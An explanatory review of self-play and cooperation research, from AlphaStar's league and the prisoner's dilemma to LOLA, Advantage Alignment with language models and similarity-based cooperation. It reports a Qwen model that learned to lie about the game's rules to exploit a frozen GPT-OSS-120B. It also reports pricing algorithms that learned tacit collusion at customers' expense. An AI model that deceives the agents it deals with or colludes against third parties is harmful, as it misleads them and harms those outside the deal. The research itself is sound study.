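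The league also depended on human data. In the smaller set-up, a version without it reached a rating of only 149. In *TStarBot-X*, an attempt to reproduce the league with less computing power, one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent and so were of little use to it.

### How many opponents a game needs

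AlphaZero mastered chess by playing its current self, while AlphaStar used a league of hundreds of players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on the shape of games that people enjoy. The paper arranges all the strategies in a game by strength, with the best at the top. The width at each height is the number of strategies that are about equally strong but beat one another in cycles. The shape narrows towards the top because there are far fewer ways to be an excellent player than a mediocre one. It also narrows towards the bottom, because losing to everyone takes some skill.

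In a simplified version of the theory, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. For example, a game might have a beginner's layer of rock, paper and scissors and one expert strategy that beats all three. A learner that has to beat only its latest opponent may cycle through those three forever. If it has to beat all three at once, only the expert strategy works. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a learner in the upper half of such a game will keep improving if its pool of opponents is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. Lower down, the pool may need to be as large as the largest layer. If the game has no cycles, a pool of one is enough, which is ordinary self-play.

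The widest layers can be enormous, and the researchers prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. Their proof uses very odd players, who first identify themselves by placing stones in a coded pattern in their own half of the board, then look up in a table which of them is supposed to win. No sensible player would do this, so training doesn't need to cover the whole cycle, though it does need to start above most of it. On this account, AlphaZero's search and AlphaStar's human games both helped by ruling out weak strategies from the start, and AlphaStar needed a league because it still started lower down.

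The researchers tested the idea on games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, using about 1,000 artificial players per game. Their learner repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its pool with the weakest player that could beat the pool on average. With a small pool the learner cycled through strategies, but above some critical pool size it reached the strongest ones in almost every experiment. No pool was large enough to do this in an artificial game made entirely of cycles.

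This evidence is good for small games but less direct for large ones. The StarCraft players in the analysis came from AlphaStar's own training, so they may not be typical of the game. A designer also can't use the theory to choose a pool size, because measuring the widest layer would require searching the entire game, which would be enough to solve it.

### What each role is trained to do

All of AlphaStar's learners received the same basic reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a human build order, but the roles differed mainly in their opponents. For main agents, difficulty weighting makes training favour robustness over a high average win rate. If a main agent beats 19 opponents 95% of the time and always loses to a twentieth, its average win rate across them is about 90%, but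 most of its training games are against the twentieth.

A main exploiter has a much narrower task, which *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes as learning only strategies that defeat the main agent. Suppose the main agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The exploiter's best reply is to play paper every time, which wins an average of 0.1 points per round but would lose every round to an opponent who always played scissors. Once the exploiter is in the pool, the main agent learns to play less rock. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes exploiters as helping the main agent improve, though they are rewarded only for winning.

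These are differences in training objectives. Vinyals and colleagues did not measure whether main agents and exploiters would treat others differently outside StarCraft, and neither did the experiments on past selves, PSRO and pool size. In the closest test, Bansal and colleagues took an agent trained in sumo wrestling and exposed it to gusts of wind with no opponent present. At the lowest force, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a policy trained only to walk. The balance it learned by wrestling carried over, but without another agent there, the test could not show whether it would still try to push others over.

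## What do copies learn when both could gain by cooperating?

In a mixed-motive game, unlike in chess, two copies can both do well or both do badly. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. The outcome depends partly on how training calculates updates to the policy.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

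| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the first player cooperates and q the probability that the second does. The first player's average payoff is

u(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

Naive self-play treats the copy's q as fixed, so it follows the partial derivative

∂u/∂p = −(1 + q)

If the policy cooperates with probability q, a cooperator earns 3q on average and a defector earns 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better by 1 + q. The updates from both seats therefore lower q, and training ends with two copies that always defect and earn 1 each.

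Suppose instead that the procedure allows for the fact that a change to the weights changes both players. Then q = p, and the payoff and its slope are

u(p, p) = 1 + 3p − p²

d/dp u(p, p) = 3 − 2p

The slope, or total derivative, is positive for every probability from 0 to 1, so the same weights now move towards cooperation and the copies end up earning 3 each, the best outcome for both. In a zero-sum game, this derivative is always zero.

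In the next table, both methods start at p = 0.5. Each seat's update adds 0.05 times the relevant slope, and p stops at 0 or 1.

| Updates so far | Copy held fixed: p | Payoff to each copy | Both copies change: p | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 | 0.70 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

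After the first naive update, the policy would earn about 2.48 against the previous version of itself, up from 2.25. But its opponent has changed in the same way, so it earns 1.93.

In a policy-gradient method, the difference is which actions a reward reinforces. Naive self-play uses each player's reward to adjust the probability of that player's own action. If it also used that reward to adjust the probability of the copy's action in the same round, the average update would follow 3 − 2p. Giving both players the sum of their rewards has the same effect. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so a player always raises it by cooperating.

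The slope stays positive all the way to p = 1 only because two rounds of mutual cooperation give a player a higher total payoff than defecting against a cooperator in one round and cooperating with a defector in the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) includes this condition in its definition of a social dilemma. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the slope would be 5 − 6p, and the copies would do best by cooperating with probability 5/6.

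Summed rewards therefore solve the problem for copies that only meet each other. But the resulting policy would earn nothing against a player who always defects, and in a single round it cannot find out who it is facing.

### Repeated games and early experiments

A policy that plays many rounds can base its moves on what the other player did before. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30, while one who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Two tit-for-tat players can therefore keep each other cooperating. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

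Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied which of these outcomes Q-learners would find. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. All the learners found the best way to play against tit-for-tat. They had difficulty with another learner, which kept changing its behaviour and started with no tendency to encourage cooperation. Learners with longer memories and longer periods of experimentation did best. Cooperation was thus much easier to learn with a partner that already returned it than with another beginner.

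In most real dilemmas, cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour, not single actions. Leibo and colleagues built two video games with this property. Both players were naive learners, but each had its own network, so this was not strictly self-play. In one game, Gathering, two players collected apples worth one point each. They could also fire a beam, and a player hit twice was removed from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earned no points by itself.

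After 40 million steps of training, the players fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. This pattern fits policies that attacked to get more apples, and it isn't evidence that they had learned anything like spite.

Larger networks made the players in Gathering more aggressive. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunted a third player and got more reward if both were near the prey when one caught it. Wolves with larger networks hunted together more. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by the difficulty of the behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. Extra capacity helped the players learn whichever difficult skill was rewarded, cooperative or not.

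### Taking the other player's learning into account

Naive learners treat each other as fixed even though both are learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that drops this assumption. Let V¹ be the first player's long-run payoff and θ₁ and θ₂ the weights of the two players. A naive learner tries to raise V¹(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to raise

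V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that the other player would take if it were a naive learner. The important point is that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the other player learns depends on how the first one behaves. The LOLA update therefore adds a term to the naive one. This term multiplies the effect of the other player's policy on V¹ by the effect of the first player's policy on the direction in which the other one learns.

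In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if one player moves towards tit-for-tat, cooperation becomes more profitable for the other, whose next learning step then moves towards cooperation. That helps the first player, so the extra term rewards the move towards tit-for-tat.

The extra term doesn't help in the one-shot game. With the payoffs above, a naive opponent's slope is −(1 + p), so the more the first player cooperates, the faster the opponent learns to defect. The extra term is −(4 − p) times the opponent's step size, so it also pushes the first player towards defection. A player can improve what its opponent learns only if its own policy can respond to the opponent's behaviour.

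Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated game in which each player scores −1 per round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners usually learned tit-for-tat. When the learners had to estimate their updates from sampled games, naive pairs again averaged −1.98 and LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

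The researchers also used a game in which a red player and a blue player collect coins. Any coin earns a point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when LOLA learners had to infer each other's policies from play instead of reading the weights.

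Each LOLA player still maximises only its own payoff, so LOLA is not a form of generosity. Against a naive learner in the repeated dilemma, a LOLA learner earned −1.28 per round and the naive learner earned −1.54. When two LOLA learners played each other, both earned −1.04.

Each LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false in self-play, where the opponent is a copy that also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, and proposes a consistent version. *LOQA* (2024) lists several other successors, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable rule. LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights.

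### Language models in social dilemmas

The players in these experiments began with no knowledge of people. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, and developers usually train them further to behave considerately, so one might expect them to keep cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights.

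The researchers used three games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1. They removed the game's name and called the actions A and B, so that the models could not simply draw on descriptions of it in their training data.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls. Each kind of item was worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both players knew all the values. They simultaneously stated how many of each they wanted. If together they asked for more than there was, the game divided the items in proportion to their requests.

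The third game, Trust-and-Split, had only ten coins to divide but let the players talk. Each player received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10, and the other valued it at 1. Each player sent one message and then made a request, and the game revealed both hands before the next round. The players could earn the most in total by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever valued them more, which would average 50 points per player per round over time.

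Trust-and-Split is a prisoner's dilemma in disguise. Suppose that a cooperative player asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one, while a greedy player always asks for ten. If both are truthful about their hands and each wins half the time, the payoffs per round are:

| | Other is cooperative | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 50 | 25 |
| Greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

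A player gains only 2.5 points by being greedy, while the other player loses 25. Under naive self-play, that gain is still enough to make greed worthwhile.

Piche and colleagues trained the models by naive self-play with GRPO, a common method that compares each reward with the average of a group. Every model family became greedy in all three games, and the models' cooperative habits delayed this at best. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began with more than the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while and then fell back, but the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play.

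In Trust-and-Split, the copies usually told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway. Lying would probably have gained them little, since a greedy copy asks for everything whatever it hears.

The researchers report no difference between training with a fixed number of rounds and training with a random number, which counters the possible objection that the models knew when the game would end. Knowing this could have discouraged cooperation, because a player has no reason to cooperate in the final round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

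They also trained Qwen models on the sum of both players' rewards, as in the calculation for the one-shot game. Pairs of these models earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, compared with 27.5 for pairs of greedy ones. But a model trained on summed rewards earned only 17.5 against a greedy one, which earned 50.6. A truthful cooperator should get 25, so the cooperative models seem to have given up coins even in some rounds where they had the winning hand.

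### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted models that would cooperate without being exploited, so they adapted Advantage Alignment, a method some of them had developed earlier for small networks. Like LOLA, it accounts for how a player's behaviour affects what the other player does, but it needs only a small change to the ordinary update.

An action's advantage is how much better the player did after it than it would do on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Write A¹(t) for the first player's advantage in round t and A²(t) for the second player's. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹(t) with

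A¹(t) + βγ A²(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A¹(k), summed over all rounds k before t

The sum measures how well the first player has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. The number γ, slightly below 1, sets how quickly older rounds lose weight, and β scales the whole term. If β is 0, the method is ordinary self-play.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. If the first player's advantage was −1 two rounds ago and −2 in the last round, the sum is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × (−1) = −2.61. If the first player's current action gives the other player an advantage of +1, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × (−2.61), or about −1.17, and training makes this helpful action less likely. If the first player's earlier advantages had been +1 and +2 instead, the term would be about +1.17 and training would make helping more likely.

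After a run of bad rounds, the term also gives positive credit to an action that hurts the other player, even if the first player gains nothing from it at the time, so the rule trains retaliation as well as cooperation. Training requires both players' advantages, which are easy to get in self-play, but the finished model plays without them.

The researchers trained eight Qwen models this way for each game, using different random seeds. In half the training games the opponent was a past self instead of the current copy. These are the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

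| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some gains from cooperation in return for much better protection against greedy players. They also exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat. When paired with their own copies in Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 each, about 86% of the possible maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy players.

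The average of 41.6 covers eight seeds in Trust-and-Split, two of which became greedy. If the copies in those two runs earned the usual 27.5, the other six runs averaged about 46. The failed runs eventually developed a numerical mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, and their language deteriorated. The method also failed in all three runs on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it. The successful results with Advantage Alignment therefore all come from one model family, while naive self-play led to greedy play in every family they tried.

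With β at 0, every run became greedy even though the models still played half their games against past versions of themselves. Removing these past selves while keeping the Advantage Alignment term lowered the average in Split No-Comm from about 111 to 83, the greedy level. A pool of past selves gives a learner little reason to cooperate if none of them returns cooperation, but it can help keep cooperation stable once a different update has produced it.

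Simply instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Learning to exploit a fixed model

A model that learns can easily exploit one that does not. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights they kept frozen. They rewarded the Qwen model only for its own score in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, it began to score higher at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing.

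In some games it did this by lying about the rules. If GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the Qwen model had scissors, the Qwen model would say that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in one published example it reasoned about arithmetic without considering that the other player might be lying. A similar attempt against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, began to succeed after about 150 steps, but the researchers ran it only once.

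Both targets were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models, or even about the same models at higher effort. It does show how much the opponent affects what a model learns from a self-regarding reward. The Qwen models told the truth about their hands when playing greedy copies, but one learned to deceive a trusting opponent under the same kind of reward. A new learner playing a frozen model trained with Advantage Alignment found no way to gain by cheating and learned to cooperate.

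### Training with varied partners

Advantage Alignment changes the update rule, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues report in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that changing the opponents can be enough to produce cooperation. They trained small networks that could remember everything that had happened so far in a 100-round game. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1.

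A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a simple player generated at random. The simple player's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Some of these players returned cooperation and others ignored it. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

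Weis and colleagues trained learners to maximise only their own reward, using either A2C, a standard method, or a new method that plans with a learned model of the game. Across ten seeds, learners of both types came to cooperate with each other.

The learners defected when the researchers removed the simple players. They also defected when the simple players stayed but the learners were told at the start what kind of opponent they had, so playing against a varied group does not by itself make a learner more cooperative. The first result is harder to interpret for the planning method, because the researchers also removed the simple players from its initial training data.

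In their explanation, a learner that meets many unknown opponents learns to adapt by identifying each one during the game and finding the best reply. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best option while keeping the larger share. Suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. An opponent who always cooperates averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per round, which is better than the 0 from always defecting or the 0.3 from alternating. The extorter averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

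Two learners that try to extort each other also adapt to each other, and both end up cooperating more. Training on those games then makes them more likely to cooperate from the start. The researchers tested these steps separately. They trained a learner against only simple players, froze it, and found that a new learner could extort the frozen one. When they trained two extorters against each other, both moved towards cooperation. With A2C, however, some of these pairs later went back to defection, depending on the random seed.

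Weis and colleagues suggest that this could work for larger models, which already adapt to what they read in a conversation. The greedy language models fit this account so far, since they had that ability but trained only against copies. But neither study trained language models against a comparable mix of partners, and a two-player prisoner's dilemma is a small test. The learners in that game also had separate weights, so their cooperation did not depend on recognising a copy.

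### When competitors learn to keep prices high

Economists have worried about the opposite problem, that self-interested learners might cooperate too well. When two firms sell the same product, a price war resembles mutual defection and keeping prices high resembles mutual cooperation. Customers, who are not players in this game, pay the higher prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others punished it by lowering theirs for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers changed the number of firms, their costs and the demand for their products. It does not establish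 whether the algorithms would keep prices high against a new rival.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that exact copies can also learn to cooperate. Both players use one table that estimates the long-run value of cooperating and defecting after each outcome of the previous round. The procedure updates the table from one player's own reward, as in naive self-play. Under certain conditions, the players move from always defecting to a cooperative policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise.

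Pavlov can't last under the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. A player who defects against it gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next, when both defect, before cooperation resumes. Since future rewards count for slightly less than present ones, defecting is worthwhile. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, the gain is only 1, and Pavlov can last if a reward in the next round counts for more than half as much as one now.

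If a payoff counts for 0.6 as much when it comes one round later, defecting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Suppose the table starts with overly optimistic values for the moves after mutual defection, 3.5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Both copies defect, and experience gradually lowers the estimate for defecting towards 2.5. Once it falls below 3, cooperating has the higher estimate, and because the copies share a table, both switch in the same round. Each then receives 3, which raises the estimate for cooperating.

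The copies still defect after a round of mutual cooperation, so for a while they alternate between cooperating and defecting. Then the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls too, and they settle into cooperating every round. If neither copy ever experiments, both always make the same move here, so the table never includes the result of defecting against a cooperator. In the one-shot calculation, each copy sampled its action independently, and the gain from that outcome was part of why they defected.

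Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that occasionally pick the action with the lower estimate, and find similar cooperation in experiments with neural networks. The result still depends on suitable starting values and on players experimenting fairly little. If both players choose completely at random while learning, always defecting is the only policy consistent with the resulting estimates, because neither player's choice affects what the other does next.

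Some evidence of learned collusion comes from outside simulations. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where more than one competitor had adopted the software.

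## Why does sharing weights not make copies cooperate?

In the prisoner's dilemma, naive self-play leaves two copies earning 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. This is strange because the copies run the same weights, so each could expect the other to decide as it does and cooperate for that reason. Philosophers have argued about this reasoning since the 1970s, but the usual training procedures don't account for it.

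### The twin argument

Suppose a person plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate in another room. Both have the same memories and information, so any reasoning that leads one to a choice will lead the other to the same choice. Either both cooperate and earn 3 each, or both defect and earn 1 each, so it seems they should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983. He also applied it to strangers, provided that all of them are rational and know that the others are.

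A copy can do better by cooperating even if the other player doesn't always make the same choice. Let r be the probability that it does. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, cooperating earns 3r on average and defecting earns r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better if r is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other player's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two theories behind the dispute. In evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, while in causal decision theory it picks the action with the best effects.

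A causal theorist replies that nothing a player does in one room affects the twin in the other. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects, so it is better either way, however alike the two players are.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A person can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the $1 million, and the small extra gain from defecting corresponds to the $1,000. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) credits Steven Brams and David Lewis with noticing the resemblance.

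Decision theorists still disagree about whether twins should cooperate. Evidential theorists point out that twins who cooperate end up richer than twins who defect. Causal theorists answer that each cooperator would have been richer still by defecting, and that the defectors never had a cooperative twin to profit from.

The two sides disagree less if someone else designs the twins. A programmer who writes one program for both players causes both of their choices, so even a causal theorist would advise writing one that cooperates. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly avoid the dispute by analysing the choices of the people who design the policies.

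### Why naive self-play learns to defect

Like a programmer, a training procedure sets the behaviour of both copies, so it could account for how each change affects both. Naive self-play doesn't, because it holds the other copy fixed and follows the resulting derivative, which favours defecting.

The results of the games also don't show that the players are copies. If both cooperate with probability p, each still draws its move separately, like two people tossing coins with the same bias. One copy therefore cooperates equally often whether the other cooperates or defects. When p is 0.5, cooperating averages 1.5 points and defecting averages 3. The results lack the correlation between moves that the twin argument depends on.

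If the copies also shared their random numbers, they would always make the same move. Cooperating would then score 3 on average and defecting 1, so the same procedure would train the policy to cooperate. Something like this happened with the copies that Bertrand and colleagues studied, as long as neither copy experimented.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the general case, in which the outcome of an action can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action itself. One example is a game against a twin that draws its move from the same policy. The main result is that if a value-based learner, such as a Q-learner, settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action the agent takes under it is optimal given that the agent has that policy.

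Against a twin, the only ratifiable policy is to always defect, because defecting earns more however likely the twin is to cooperate. A value-based learner therefore can't settle on cooperation, even though cooperating would triple its reward. This holds only if the learner finds out what defecting would earn, so copies that never experiment can still settle on cooperation.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that a learner sometimes can't reach it and so never settles. For example, a learner might face someone who can read its policy and who hides a prize behind whichever of two doors the learner is less likely to open. The only ratifiable policy is to open each door half the time. A learner that nearly always opens the door it rates higher will keep switching, because the prize moves each time its preference changes.

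One response is to compare whole policies instead of individual actions, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) proposes. In the twin's dilemma, a policy of always cooperating is worth 3 and one of always defecting is worth 1, so this comparison favours cooperation.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate if the other player can detect a willingness to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a game in which two designers each submit a policy. Each policy receives a number indicating how different the two are, and then they play one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

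In one example, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player's policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. That number is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

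Suppose one designer lowers the threshold to 0.9 so that the policy will sometimes defect. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so this policy cooperates only when its noise is 0.8 or less. It therefore defects in 20% of games, which gains it 0.2 points on average. But the other policy also receives a higher number than before and defects in 10% of games. The first policy loses 3 points each time, or 0.3 on average. Overall, lowering the threshold reduces the first policy's average from 3 to 2.9.

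This cooperation requires the number to be credible and to depend on the policies. If every pair of policies received the same number, the game would have only its original equilibrium, mutual defection. With this kind of noise, the other player's cooperation must also be worth at least twice as much as the gain from defecting. Two policies that always defect are still in equilibrium, so the signal makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

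Ordinary learning did not find the cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, in which full cooperation scored −1 for each player and full defection scored −5. The two networks had separate weights and took turns improving against each other. In all 26 runs, at least one network ended below −5, and the average score was −5.26. Cooperation is difficult to learn this way because a policy of cooperating only with similar players is worth learning only if the opponent already has one.

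The researchers then gave each network preliminary training to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random policies. In the games against the copy, every change to the weights changed both players, so this training favoured cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully afterwards, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average across all runs was −2.77. The researchers also gave the networks a measure of similarity, which ordinary self-play doesn't provide.

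### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that need no such signal, because they infer from their own beliefs how similar others are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its surroundings and treats its own policy separately. The proposed agent has beliefs about "universes", each describing both the agent and its surroundings, so it predicts its own actions the same way it predicts what it will see.

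Suppose an agent thinks it and its twin are equally likely to both cooperate or both defect. If it treats its choice as separate from these beliefs, the twin has a 50% chance of cooperating whatever the agent does, so cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. If it treats its choice as part of what it is predicting, choosing to cooperate rules out the possibility that both defect, and choosing to defect rules out the possibility that both cooperate. Cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

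The paper proves that, under one main condition, agents of this kind come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The beliefs only have to fit what the agent sees, so an agent that always defects might never learn whether it was right about what would happen if it cooperated.

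The condition is that each agent starts by giving some probability to the true description of itself and its surroundings. This is hard to meet because an agent's best policy depends on which policies it thinks the other might have. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list of possibilities, adding it may change the second agent's best policy to one that is missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues construct an ideal agent that avoids this loop. It considers every universe a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Describing one program twice takes less space than describing two different programs, so the agent is inclined from the start to expect others like itself.

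Current language models fall short of the ideal agents in these theorems, and not only in computing power. A language model learns to predict text before it learns to act, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers then usually treat the predictor only as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever worked in the past.

Self-prediction may not be enough for cooperation in practice either. Weis and colleagues based their planning method on this theory, using one model to predict a learner's own actions, observations and rewards. The learners still defected when they trained only against each other, but they had separate weights, so the experiment did not test exact copies.

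### OpenAI Five

In OpenAI Five, one set of weights both cooperated and competed with itself. Dota 2 has two teams of five heroes, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, every hero ran the same network, with inputs that indicated which hero it was controlling and which units were on its team. The policy played 80% of its training games against its latest version, and in those games all ten heroes had identical weights.

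Heroes earned individual rewards for such things as collecting gold and lost a point for dying. The designers also wanted them to care about their teammates' rewards, so they introduced a number called team spirit, τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the average for its team is ρ̄, its reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

With a team spirit of 0, each hero keeps what it earns. With a team spirit of 1, all five share equally. The training procedure also subtracted the enemy team's average from every hero's reward, which made the game zero-sum. Suppose that one hero earns 10 points and the other nine earn nothing:

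| Team spirit | Hero who earned the points | Each teammate | Each enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All ten heroes may be copies, but one hero's success benefits its four teammates whenever team spirit is above 0 and hurts its five opponents at every setting.

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the designers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1. In a later run from scratch, they kept it at 0.3 for about 13 days and then raised it to 0.8. They had planned to raise it to 1, but the new policy matched OpenAI Five's skill before they did.

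Team spirit started low because a hero learns basic skills faster when its reward depends mostly on its own actions. In a comparison limited to early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very beginning and 0.5 soon afterwards. Even at 0, teammates were not rivals, because each still received 5 points for a win and shared the reward for destroying enemy buildings.

Subtracting the enemy team's average reward also removed a reason for copies on opposite teams to leave each other alone. A hero earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected. If all ten heroes had peacefully collected 1,000 gold each, every hero would have earned 6 points before the subtraction and nothing after it (ignoring an adjustment that made later rewards smaller).

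### Language models that are told they face a copy

Language models' training data includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and perhaps of the twin argument, so models might cooperate more if they were told they were playing themselves. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B.

The models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player who put in one point therefore got back only 0.8, and the other player also received 0.8. Each player earned 16 points if both put in everything and 10 if both put in nothing, but each did better by keeping its own points.

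In the first study, GPT-4o played Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that its opponent was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was the same model. They also told each model to prioritise either the common good or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games per condition for each combination of instructions. A second study repeated the first with different wording. The models no longer had to explain their reasoning, and the researchers stopped reminding them in every round who the opponent was.

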